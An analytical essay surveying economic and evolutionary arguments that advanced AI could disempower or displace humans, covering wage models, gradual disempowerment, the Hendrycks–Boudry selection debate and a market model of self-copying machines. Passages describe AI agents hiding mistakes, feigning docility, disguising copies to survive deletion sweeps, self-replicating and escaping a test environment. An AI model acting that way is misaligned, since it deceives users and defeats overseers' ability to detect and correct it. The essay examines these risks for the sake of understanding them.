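Economists often answer fears of automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or clean 4 rooms, while a person can write 1 report or clean 2 rooms. The machine is better at both, but in the time each takes to clean a room, the machine could write 25 reports and the person only half of one. The machine's owner therefore gains by hiring the person to clean.

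The argument is correct, but it doesn't determine how much a human cleaner will earn. If machines become so plentiful that some of them clean rooms too, she can charge no more per room than they do. She cleans half as many rooms in an hour as a machine, so her hourly wage is half the machine's hourly cost, or 50 cents if the machine costs one dollar.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In the model, AI can in principle do all valuable work, and computing power ("compute") grows without limit. AI eventually takes on every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. People may still do work the economy can grow without, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. For both kinds of work, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Total compute keeps growing while the human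 contribution stays fixed, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

Reaching that limit could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for a human brain and 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity, and machine capacity would have to grow about eight-millionfold before the human share of total computation fell to 1 percent. But a program doesn't have to use as much computation as a brain to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. The lower range would leave plenty of work for people, but billions of agents would leave much less.

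Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than Hanson. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than before AI, because a group of people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Employers in the AI economy therefore have to pay them at least what they could earn there. Wages do not keep falling because the price of compute, measured in output, stays constant, whereas in Hanson's model it falls steadily.

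The zone would need land and energy, however, and its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if such resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and because people own these resources as well as their labour. Even with a fixed supply, the sum of wages and income from land would rise, but people who own no land might not share in the gain.

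Even if comparative advantage guarantees a person something useful to do, her wage may not cover the cost of her subsistence. For example, a worker who needs a field to feed herself is worth employing only if she produces more value than the field would as a site for solar panels.

### Two populations drawing on the same resources

The economist Anton Korinek models this competition for resources in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Economists normally treat people as agents with wants and machines as objects that people own, but Korinek describes both in the same way. Each absorbs resources to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies labour. A population grows when its members receive more than their subsistence cost and shrinks when they receive less.

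With land fixed at one unit, output in the simplest version is:

Y = (A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−τ</sup>

L<sub>h</sub> and L<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of humans and machines, A<sub>h</sub> and A<sub>m</sub> are their productivities, and τ is the importance of land. If s<sub>h</sub> and s<sub>m</sub> are their subsistence costs, adding machines to a human economy allows it to support more humans only when:

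(1 − τ) × A<sub>m</sub>/s<sub>m</sub> > A<sub>h</sub>/s<sub>h</sub>

Suppose that land's share is 0.2, that humans and machines are equally productive, and that a human needs one unit of resources. An extra machine adds only 0.8 units to output, because it crowds the land. If the machine needs 0.9 units, it takes 0.1 units that could have supported people, so humans and machines are competitors. If it needs only 0.5 units, it leaves 0.3 for others. Korinek calls such machines symbiotic, since they can support a larger human population than could exist without them.

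So better machines could benefit humans, but whether they do depends on who owns the land. At one extreme, humans own all of it, and machines receive just enough to keep running. At the other, machines own it, and humans survive only if they can earn enough to live on. In the example with the more efficient machine, they can't, so no humans remain. Korinek argues that the economy would carry on without them, with machines producing for other machines, because firms don't need human customers if others have money to spend.

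Korinek then lets the productivity of machines grow indefinitely. The value of human labour and the number of humans both tend to zero, with three exceptions:

- Humans keep all the property, and machines receive only their subsistence cost.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human goods.
- Machines can't do without some good that only human labour can provide.

The second exception is unlikely to hold on Earth, where people and data centres both use land and energy. The third would require some permanent human skill that machines depend on. The remaining exception is property, but *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) lists ways machines could acquire it, including saving more patiently than people, extracting money through superior intelligence, and using force. The paper suggests paying every human a subsistence income, reserving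 some property for humans only, or steering technology in directions that help humans.

Hanson's model ends with people out of work, whereas Korinek's can end with human extinction because it assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that populations rise and fall with income. That assumption fits rich countries today poorly, since people there have fewer children than their parents did despite being able to afford more. But extinction in the model doesn't depend on people having too many children, because the growing machine population is enough to price people out of food unless somebody supports them.

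### The case for ownership

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation will probably make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence. They still expect most people to be vastly better off, living on investments, rents and government payments. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

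Barnett and his co-authors draw their main comparison with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce. Citizens, the other 6 percent, receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. The co-authors suggest that all humans could live like Qatari citizens, with robots in the role of the migrants. They calculate that if output in the United States rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average.

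Rich countries already spend between 15 and 35 percent of output on social programmes, up from less than 10 percent in the early twentieth century. Much of this money goes to people who don't work, such as the old and the disabled. Rich people would presumably have stopped these payments if they had the political power.

The comparison with Qatar leaves out that Qatari citizens control the police and can send the migrants home. It also leaves out people who are citizens of countries that don't grow rich from AI. Barnett and his co-authors admit that people without capital might starve, but consider this risk quite small in high-income democracies. Most of the world's population lives elsewhere, and a country with neither AI companies nor valuable resources would have little to tax.

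Ownership would protect humans against machines only if the machines respected it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the Virginia Law Review, propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Without rights, an AI with its own goals has little to lose by attacking people who might shut it down, and people have reason to act first. These rights would let both sides gain from many small trades, and the prospect of more would give them a reason to keep the peace.

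Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, with the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it can earn money and own property, it can buy paperclips instead of stealing them and risking deactivation, after which it would get no more. Barnett limits this example to an AI of roughly human ability and concedes that some goals would remain incompatible with the law. A commenter objected that the AI would still look for crimes it could get away with, because it might lack the strong desire to fit in that keeps most humans from spending their time planning such crimes.

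Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace only if both have something to offer. In Hanson's model, the value of human labour falls to 1/32 of its initial level in a decade, so a machine would soon lose very little by no longer hiring people. People would still have land and shares to trade, but a machine that could safely seize land would avoid paying rent. People would then have to rely on a legal system strong enough to punish the theft, and probably on other machines with an interest in upholding that system.

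Giving AI systems property rights also conflicts with Korinek's model, in which humans are safest when machines own nothing. Property rights might make AI systems more peaceful in the short run but let the most patient and productive of them buy up scarce resources over the long run. Neither Barnett's argument nor Salib and Goldstein's rules out this danger, because buying resources is not a crime.

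*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes how owners of capital could fall behind even other humans. British landowners kept their estates through the industrial revolution, but factories gave much higher returns than land, and industrialists who started with far less soon overtook them. AI may likewise create new forms of capital that today's savers don't own.

Landowners can fall behind the rest of the economy without becoming poor, however. If a landowner's assets grow at 20 percent a year while the economy grows at 45 percent, she is about seven times richer after a decade, even though her share of the economy has fallen by more than 90 percent. She becomes poorer in absolute terms only if the prices of the things she needs rise more than sevenfold.

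### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most detailed argument that ownership won't be enough. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. They consider the second reason at least as important as the first, though easy to overlook because the systems have always needed people.

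In the United States, wages have made up around 60 percent of output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Firms produce what ordinary people want because those people have money, and they have it mainly because firms need their work. If AI does the work, less of the money goes to people, and less of what firms produce is based on what people want.

Some displacement could begin well before AI matches human workers. Employers pay taxes and meet safety rules for each person they employ, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. Students and firms may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire soon. This would leave people less skilled than they would otherwise have been and make replacing them more attractive.

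Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, share and select ideas among themselves could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

States depend on their citizens, and this restrains even dictators, who may fall if their police refuse to fire on a crowd. A state with automated police and an automated economy would no longer face this restraint.

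The most important step in the argument is that these changes reinforce one another. Someone who relies on shares for her income relies on a state to enforce her claim to them. Without wages, she has nothing to fall back on if the state stops enforcing it. AI companies can also win friendlier laws by lobbying, and those laws make them richer still. A remedy that looks adequate in one area, such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, therefore assumes that people still have power in another.

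In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that states may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. But he argues that this would concentrate power in a few capital owners, executives and officials rather than take it from all humans. If AI systems do what their owners want, he sees little reason why the leaders of the dominant countries and companies would lose control of them.

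This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, though it doesn't reassure most people. The most likely answer is that leaders compete with one another. A head of government whose rivals let AI make military and economic decisions in seconds may have to do the same, and may be able to keep the right to overrule the system only if she hardly ever uses it. An obedient AI doesn't solve this, because she has good reason to order it to act without waiting for her. This answer leaves open whether rivals could agree to slow down together.

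The early resistance that Jedlička expects would also matter here, because strikes and protests work best while firms still need workers and states still need taxpayers and soldiers. Fear alone could start this resistance, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. However, a gradual change may give people no obvious moment to act.

### The intelligence curse

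*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a world of advanced AI to countries that depend on oil or minerals. Political scientists call these rentier states, because their governments collect rents from a resource instead of taxing productive citizens. Many such governments spend little on schools or roads beyond what it takes to extract and export the resource. Countries rich in resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". The intelligence curse would be the same effect, with AI as the resource.

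The argument applies to firms as well as states. Companies treat skilled employees well because they might leave, and governments pay for education partly because educated people pay more tax. Drago and Laine conclude that both will stop investing in people when AI brings in the money instead. They argue that this holds even if parents always want human teachers, because somebody still has to pay the teachers. They also expect AI to be a worse resource curse than oil, because oil runs out and a government funded by it still needs people to run the ministries and the army.

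The theory suggests measuring the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in those countries, governments would have the incentives that Drago and Laine describe.

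But those incentives don't always lead to neglect. Drago and Laine themselves quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

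Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. A ruler who fears an uprising may fund hospitals and schools to win support, while one who doesn't may keep the money. Norway, which was a well-run democracy before it found oil, uses its oil revenue for the public. The resource curse is therefore a tendency that good institutions can overcome, and a country that enters the age of AI as a democracy has a better chance than the worst cases suggest. But if autocrats are generous because they fear the population, automated surveillance and policing would remove much of their reason for generosity.

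Drago and Laine add that a state that taxed its AI companies to support its people could fall behind a competitor that didn't. Based on Hanson's numbers, the disadvantage would probably be small. After ten years of growth at 45 percent, today's output would be about 1 percent of the total, so a state could maintain present living standards for a slightly larger population with about 1.3 percent of its output.

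That calculation assumes that food, housing and energy become cheap along with everything else. If they don't, supporting people means giving up land and electricity that machines could have used, and a state under serious military threat might find even a few percent hard to spare.

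## The Darwinian argument and the domestication reply

In economic models such as Hanson's and Korinek's, machine workers get cheaper over the years, but their character stays fixed. Hendrycks argues that real AI systems would become more devious. If companies and armies keep the systems that do best and drop the rest, the traits that helped the survivors become common, including traits that nobody asked for.

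The argument consists of two claims, and a reader can accept one without the other. The first is that natural selection will shape AI systems, perhaps more than their designers do. The second is that the systems it shapes will harm people.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed what a population needs for natural selection to occur. Its members must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). The conditions do not include having DNA or being alive.

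Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects many different systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because a varied group usually makes better decisions than a single expert. Developers build new models from the code, data and designs of earlier ones, and rivals imitate whatever succeeds, so models resemble their predecessors even when nobody copies them exactly. Customers also buy some models far more than others. Web browsers have already evolved this way. Microsoft ended Internet Explorer in 2022, and its successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design has spread to a rival's product.

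Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)] ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies each member leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and d is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, the extent to which members with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term, E(w × d), measures how the trait changes during copying.

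Suppose five AI agents hide their mistakes from users (z = 1) and five report them (z = 0). Users like agents that never seem to err, so companies make three copies of each agent that hides mistakes and one copy of each honest agent, then retire the originals. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the share of agents that hide mistakes rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent. But if developers find a third of the dishonest copies and retrain them to report mistakes, the second term is −0.5 and the share stays at 50 percent. Users could also make the covariance negative by refusing to buy agents that hide mistakes.

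The equation is true in all of these cases, so it gives no reason to expect one over another. It is a bookkeeping tool, not the formal model of AI risk that the economist Tyler Cowen has asked for. Lewontin's conditions are just as easy to meet, and cars and breakfast cereals probably meet them too.

Hendrycks therefore needs the stronger claim that selection will overpower design, and his main evidence is the history of AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. The deep learning systems that replaced such programs teach themselves, perform much better and are far harder to understand. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because competition rewarded performance. He adds that selection depends on the number of generations, not years, and that AI systems might one day go through many generations in a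 few minutes.

When developers switched to deep learning, they gave up a safety property to stay competitive. But they still chose which systems to build and sell, so the switch doesn't show that they had lost control of the selection.

### Why selection might favour selfishness

Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers then mate again sooner. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon die out. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often in ways that harm others, whether or not the agent intends anything. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense.

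He expects several selfish traits to spread. A company is less likely to drop an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily switch off. An AI that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, so it attracts more customers. Developers reward answers that people believe to be true, so an AI that knows more than its judges can do better by telling them what they expect to hear.

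Animals do sometimes help one another, and biologists have two main explanations. One is kin selection, in which a gene for helping spreads because the help goes to relatives who carry the same gene. According to a rule named after the biologist William Hamilton, this happens when

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness of the two animals, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring can spread if a sibling gains more than two. An AI has no such relationship with a human. With r at zero, no benefit to the human is large enough. But r is 1 between an AI and its exact copy, so kin selection could make AI systems help each other, possibly against people.

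The other explanation is reciprocity. An animal may help a partner because the partner will return the favour, or because a reputation for helping brings help from others. Reciprocity works only while the partner has something to offer. Hendrycks points out that even selfish people depend heavily on other people, whereas AI systems eventually might not depend on anyone. Proposals to keep peace with AI systems through trade have the same weakness.

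All of this is plausible for machines that copy themselves. If people make the copies, however, an AI can spread by pleasing them.

### What breeders can select for

In *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks uses this undemanding definition to show that AI will undergo natural selection, and then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree as far as the definition goes, but argue that the difference is crucial to predicting which traits evolve.

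The domestication reply relies on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions. AI differs from typical wild animals on three of them.

| | Wild animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mostly small, random changes | Deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier models, including competitors' |
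| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and mating | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

The first two differences are not very reassuring. Bacteria often take genes from unrelated bacteria, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Boudry and Friederich themselves put most weight on who does the selecting. Owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient.

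Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI models have so far been closer to dogs than to cats. A company decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that human control is too narrow a criterion and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from wild populations. Whether or not AI models count as domesticated, the prediction about them requires only that people choose which models to copy, and choose well.

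Competition might stop people from choosing well when they select AI systems. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

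They concede that AI differs from both technologies. It has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and its makers don't understand its inner workings. They reply that farmers bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But another difference weakens the comparison with airlines. A plane crash is public and everyone knows which airline to blame, whereas an agent that hides its mistakes may leave its customers satisfied, because they can't select against a fault they never notice.

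An AI that understood how people select AIs might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that only an already selfish AI would do so, so deception is a poor explanation of how selfishness arises. For the process to be Darwinian, they say, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it, and they see no compelling reason to expect that.

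Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, suggests how selection could make AI models harmful. In the simulation, each of a model's beliefs has two values, one for how well it does on an alignment test and one for its actual effect. Repeatedly selecting models by test score can spread beliefs that look good but do harm. The models don't have to be selfish first, because a harmful belief only has to pass the test. How often this would happen to real models depends on how closely their test results match their behavior in use.

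Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI would be safe, because people breed some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also concede that AI systems would be feral if they began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Blind selection could then produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger.

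They doubt that selection would stay blind for long even then, because intelligent machines would probably design their successors deliberately. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, in which the traits of AI systems depend on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. Machines rather than people control the copying, so the case fits neither domestication nor ferality. It isn't reassuring, because selection would still act on the designers, favoring those whose successors spread widely.

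### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the virus researcher Müller, the AI researcher Steels and the evolutionary theorist Szathmáry warn that AI systems may soon become able to undergo Darwinian evolution in their components, learning rules and operating conditions. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. These correspond closely to domestication and ferality.

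Müller and colleagues are less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeding would keep AI under control. People can control dogs partly because people are much cleverer, and centuries of breeding dogs for obedience or hunting have not changed that. But developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which closes the gap in intelligence that helps make control possible.

Many people and groups also select AI models, and they want different things. A safety team may reject a model that a marketing department or a criminal would gladly copy. Dogs have had many breeders too, some of whom wanted vicious animals, but a vicious dog has only a few litters, while anyone who obtains a dangerous model can make as many copies as their hardware allows.

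Their third objection is that imperfect control selects for programs that evade it, much as pesticides select for resistant insects. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a program are running without permission, along with one copy that happens to disguise itself. A sweep that deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies leaves 100 of them, and a second leaves one, so the disguised copy is now half the population. If both kinds then multiply equally fast, a third sweep leaves about a hundred disguised copies for every ordinary one.

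Boudry responded in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", published in July. Both sides want more evolutionary thinking in debates about AI and less attention to the moment when it reaches human-level intelligence. They also agree that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but Boudry's main complaint was that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer essay he condensed into the letter, Boudry notes that many of their examples are techniques that vary and select prompts or whole models, with people setting the benchmarks and controlling reproduction at every stage.

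Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, suppose a fault appears once in a million tasks. It has only about a 1 percent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but if copies of the model carry out 100 million tasks a day, it will appear about 100 times daily.

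Müller and colleagues address how close the danger is by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers through security weaknesses and installed copies there. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Deceptive systems could also gain leverage over people and use it to acquire the ability to replicate. Because the worst outcome is the collapse of human society, they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm.

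Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution can also lead to deaths. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic because of a risk of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He accepts that risks of irreversible catastrophe may deserve special treatment. He also says that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour, as developers would judge AI. Breeders do work this way, but overlooking a dog's rare fits of temper leaves a breeder with one dangerous dog, whereas a developer may sell a system with a rare, overlooked fault to millions of people.

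Boudry also denies that current AI systems have goals the way animals do. An animal has lasting drives tied to its own survival, while a language model has a narrow target and does nothing until somebody gives it a task. Readers of the essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals over increasingly long periods. One pointed to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. An agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing its task, even if it has no drive to survive.

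Boudry draws some hope about feral AI from biology. Parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, and evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side. He expects people to use docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones. But a parasite that kills every host dies with them, whereas machines that ran their own power stations and factories would not need people to survive. The parasite comparison therefore gives little reassurance about human extinction, the outcome that matters most.

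The two sides are closer on policy, since Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Enforcing any such rule would require a way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose checking for five things:

- the system can create new instances of itself without help
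- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
- something selects among the results, such as sales, benchmark scores or success at avoiding detection
- it can reach outside resources, such as cloud computers or robots

Some of these already occur together, as in an agent Rana and Singh cite that revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it works. Researchers could settle much of the dispute about timing by checking AI systems against their list.

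Both sides mostly assume that humans and AI would evolve as separate parties. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest that the two might instead come to depend on each other so deeply that they form a single new unit of evolution. One precedent is the mitochondrion, which descends from a free-living bacterium and now supplies energy inside most kinds of human cell.

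### What depends on the word "selfish"

Suppose a translation program does exactly what its owner asks, sells well and leaves a human translator without clients. By Hendrycks's definition it is selfish, because its spread harms her. Boudry and Friederich would call it docile, because they reserve "selfish" for agents that want their own survival or reproduction, whatever their designers want. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every fact about the program.

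The broader definition makes Hendrycks's conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could even describe a cocker spaniel's genes as selfish, since they produce floppy ears that lead people to breed the dogs and so copy the genes. If "selfish" covers that, selection can favour AI systems that are selfish but as docile as a pet dog. Hendrycks also needs the narrower meaning to conclude that such systems would seize power.

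The argument over whether AI can deceive is also partly about what "deceive" means. Boudry says that a language model only appears to deceive, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. But an auditor who relies on a model's false report will be just as wrong whether or not the report counts as deception. Boudry's claim about propagation is also doubtful. If a model's flattering answers attract customers, its developer has a reason to reuse the training methods that produced them, so later models may inherit the tendency to flatter.

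Selection can produce bad behaviour even in agents that want nothing for themselves. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of twenty agents that used the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer. New agents with altered copies of a successful agent's instructions replaced any that went bankrupt.

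In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, mistakes cost nothing but agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, and average accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy ended at 67 percent. Charging for tokens had favoured instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and the model gets sums wrong when it doesn't write out its working. The agents didn't know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming.

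This result partly supports both sides. A harmful trait spread although nobody wanted it, as Hendrycks would predict. But the payment rules determined which trait spread, and the first market produced accurate agents. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately designed the second market to pay for wrong answers, which real customers would refuse to buy if they recognised them. The danger is therefore greatest when customers can't or don't check the work.

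Docility also protects only those who do the selecting. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the weight of all mammals on Earth. Cattle and sheep are among the most docile animals, yet they have taken over land where wild mammals once lived, because farmers wanted them there. Obedient machines could likewise displace people who don't own any. The domestication reply is a good answer to the prediction that AI systems will turn against their makers, but it doesn't address the economic arguments that people will lose work to machines.

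The remaining disagreements are about facts. Whether breeding works depends on how well developers and customers can detect harmful traits before they copy a model, and on whether human control weakens as models become more capable. Boudry is right that domestication describes AI development so far better than wild evolution does, because people have decided which models to train and sell. But this doesn't show that people can keep control of the copying or that their tests are good enough to detect harmful traits.

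How easily AI could go feral is also an empirical question. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped domestication, notes that breeding can leave them poorly suited to life in the wild, yet many have survived there. A cat that leaves home can live on mice, but an AI model that escaped its owner would need powerful computers and electricity, and would have to steal them or earn the money to pay for them.

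## A market model in which self-copying machines win

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's Darwinian argument lacked a formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen noted that economics and evolutionary biology are full of such models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one.

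Cowen wanted a model to reflect that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to allow for principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. If an agent cares only about its average reward, it can pay its employer a fixed fee and keep everything it produces, which gives it a full incentive to work well. If AIs did no useful work, people would stop investing in them.

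*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), models a market in which machines work for firms that people own and compete directly only with other machines. Cowen welcomed an early draft in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title in October 2023, and Ely presented the work in the Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford in June 2025.

### Machines that make machines

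The model economy has three goods: hardware, electricity and consumption goods. Consumption goods stand for everything people want. Firms combine hardware with electricity to produce output, and each unit of output can become either a new machine or a consumption good. The supply of electricity is fixed, and machines last for only one round of production.

For illustration, suppose that there are 100 units of electricity and that H machines produce 400H ÷ (100 + H) units of output.

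| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People are best off with 100 machines. Any more would have to share the same electricity, so they would add less to output than it costs to replace them.

In Ely and Szentes's model, software in each machine determines how the machine's output is divided. The machine makes h copies of itself, where h is set by the software, and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. Each copy has the same software. People do best when h is 1, because each of the 100 machines then replaces itself and makes one consumption good. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it, but nobody can rewrite the software.

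A market equilibrium is a set of prices at which firms make as much profit as they can and buyers want exactly as much of each good as sellers offer. It is evolutionarily stable if a few machines whose software has changed, perhaps through a copying error, can't multiply faster than the rest.

### A small advantage in copying

Suppose for now that buyers treat all machines alike. A variant appears that makes 1 percent more copies of itself per generation than ordinary machines do, and at first there is one of it for every million of them. It draws level after n generations, where

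1.01<sup>n</sup> = 1,000,000

so n is about 1,390. A variant with a 10 percent advantage needs only about 145 generations. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, derive a more general rule for populations that suffer random shocks. On average, catching up takes at least the logarithm of the initial disadvantage divided by the difference in growth rates.

The variant with the 1 percent advantage stays rare for most of this time. It makes up only 2 percent of machines after 1,000 generations, but 75 percent after 1,500. The time in years depends on the length of a generation. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put it at three months to a year, so 1,390 generations would take about 350 to 1,390 years. Software that copied itself every hour would take 58 days.

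### Why prices may not correct it

If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine runs, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose that machines with h above 1 are worth nothing, and that a firm owns one that makes 1.5 copies of itself. Running it would take a unit of electricity, which in the example costs as much as one consumption good, and would produce 1.5 worthless copies and half a consumption good. The firm would lose money, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the variant dies out.

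Ely and Szentes prove that perfect transparency makes prices like these possible, but not that a market would arrive at them. The same efficient economy is also in equilibrium when every type of machine has the same price, and in that case self-promoting machines spread.

In the more realistic case, buyers see only a noisy reading, which is the number of copies a machine made plus a random error. Suppose that the error is never larger than 0.1. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading falls between 0.9 and 1.1, and only a reading outside that range proves that a machine is not ordinary. Even if buyers destroy all the copies made by any machine that gives itself away, a variant multiplies each generation by

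h × (the probability that its reading looks normal)

An ordinary machine multiplies by 1. The next table assumes that errors become steadily less likely as they get larger, until their probability reaches zero at 0.1.

| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.00095 |

The variant that makes the most extra copies disappears quickly, but those that make 1 percent or 0.1 percent more copies multiply. Halving the number of extra copies halves the advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, because a small excess shows only when the random error is close to its maximum. More accurate readings don't remove the problem, since some excess is always small enough to escape detection. Ely and Szentes conclude that every efficient equilibrium is unstable.

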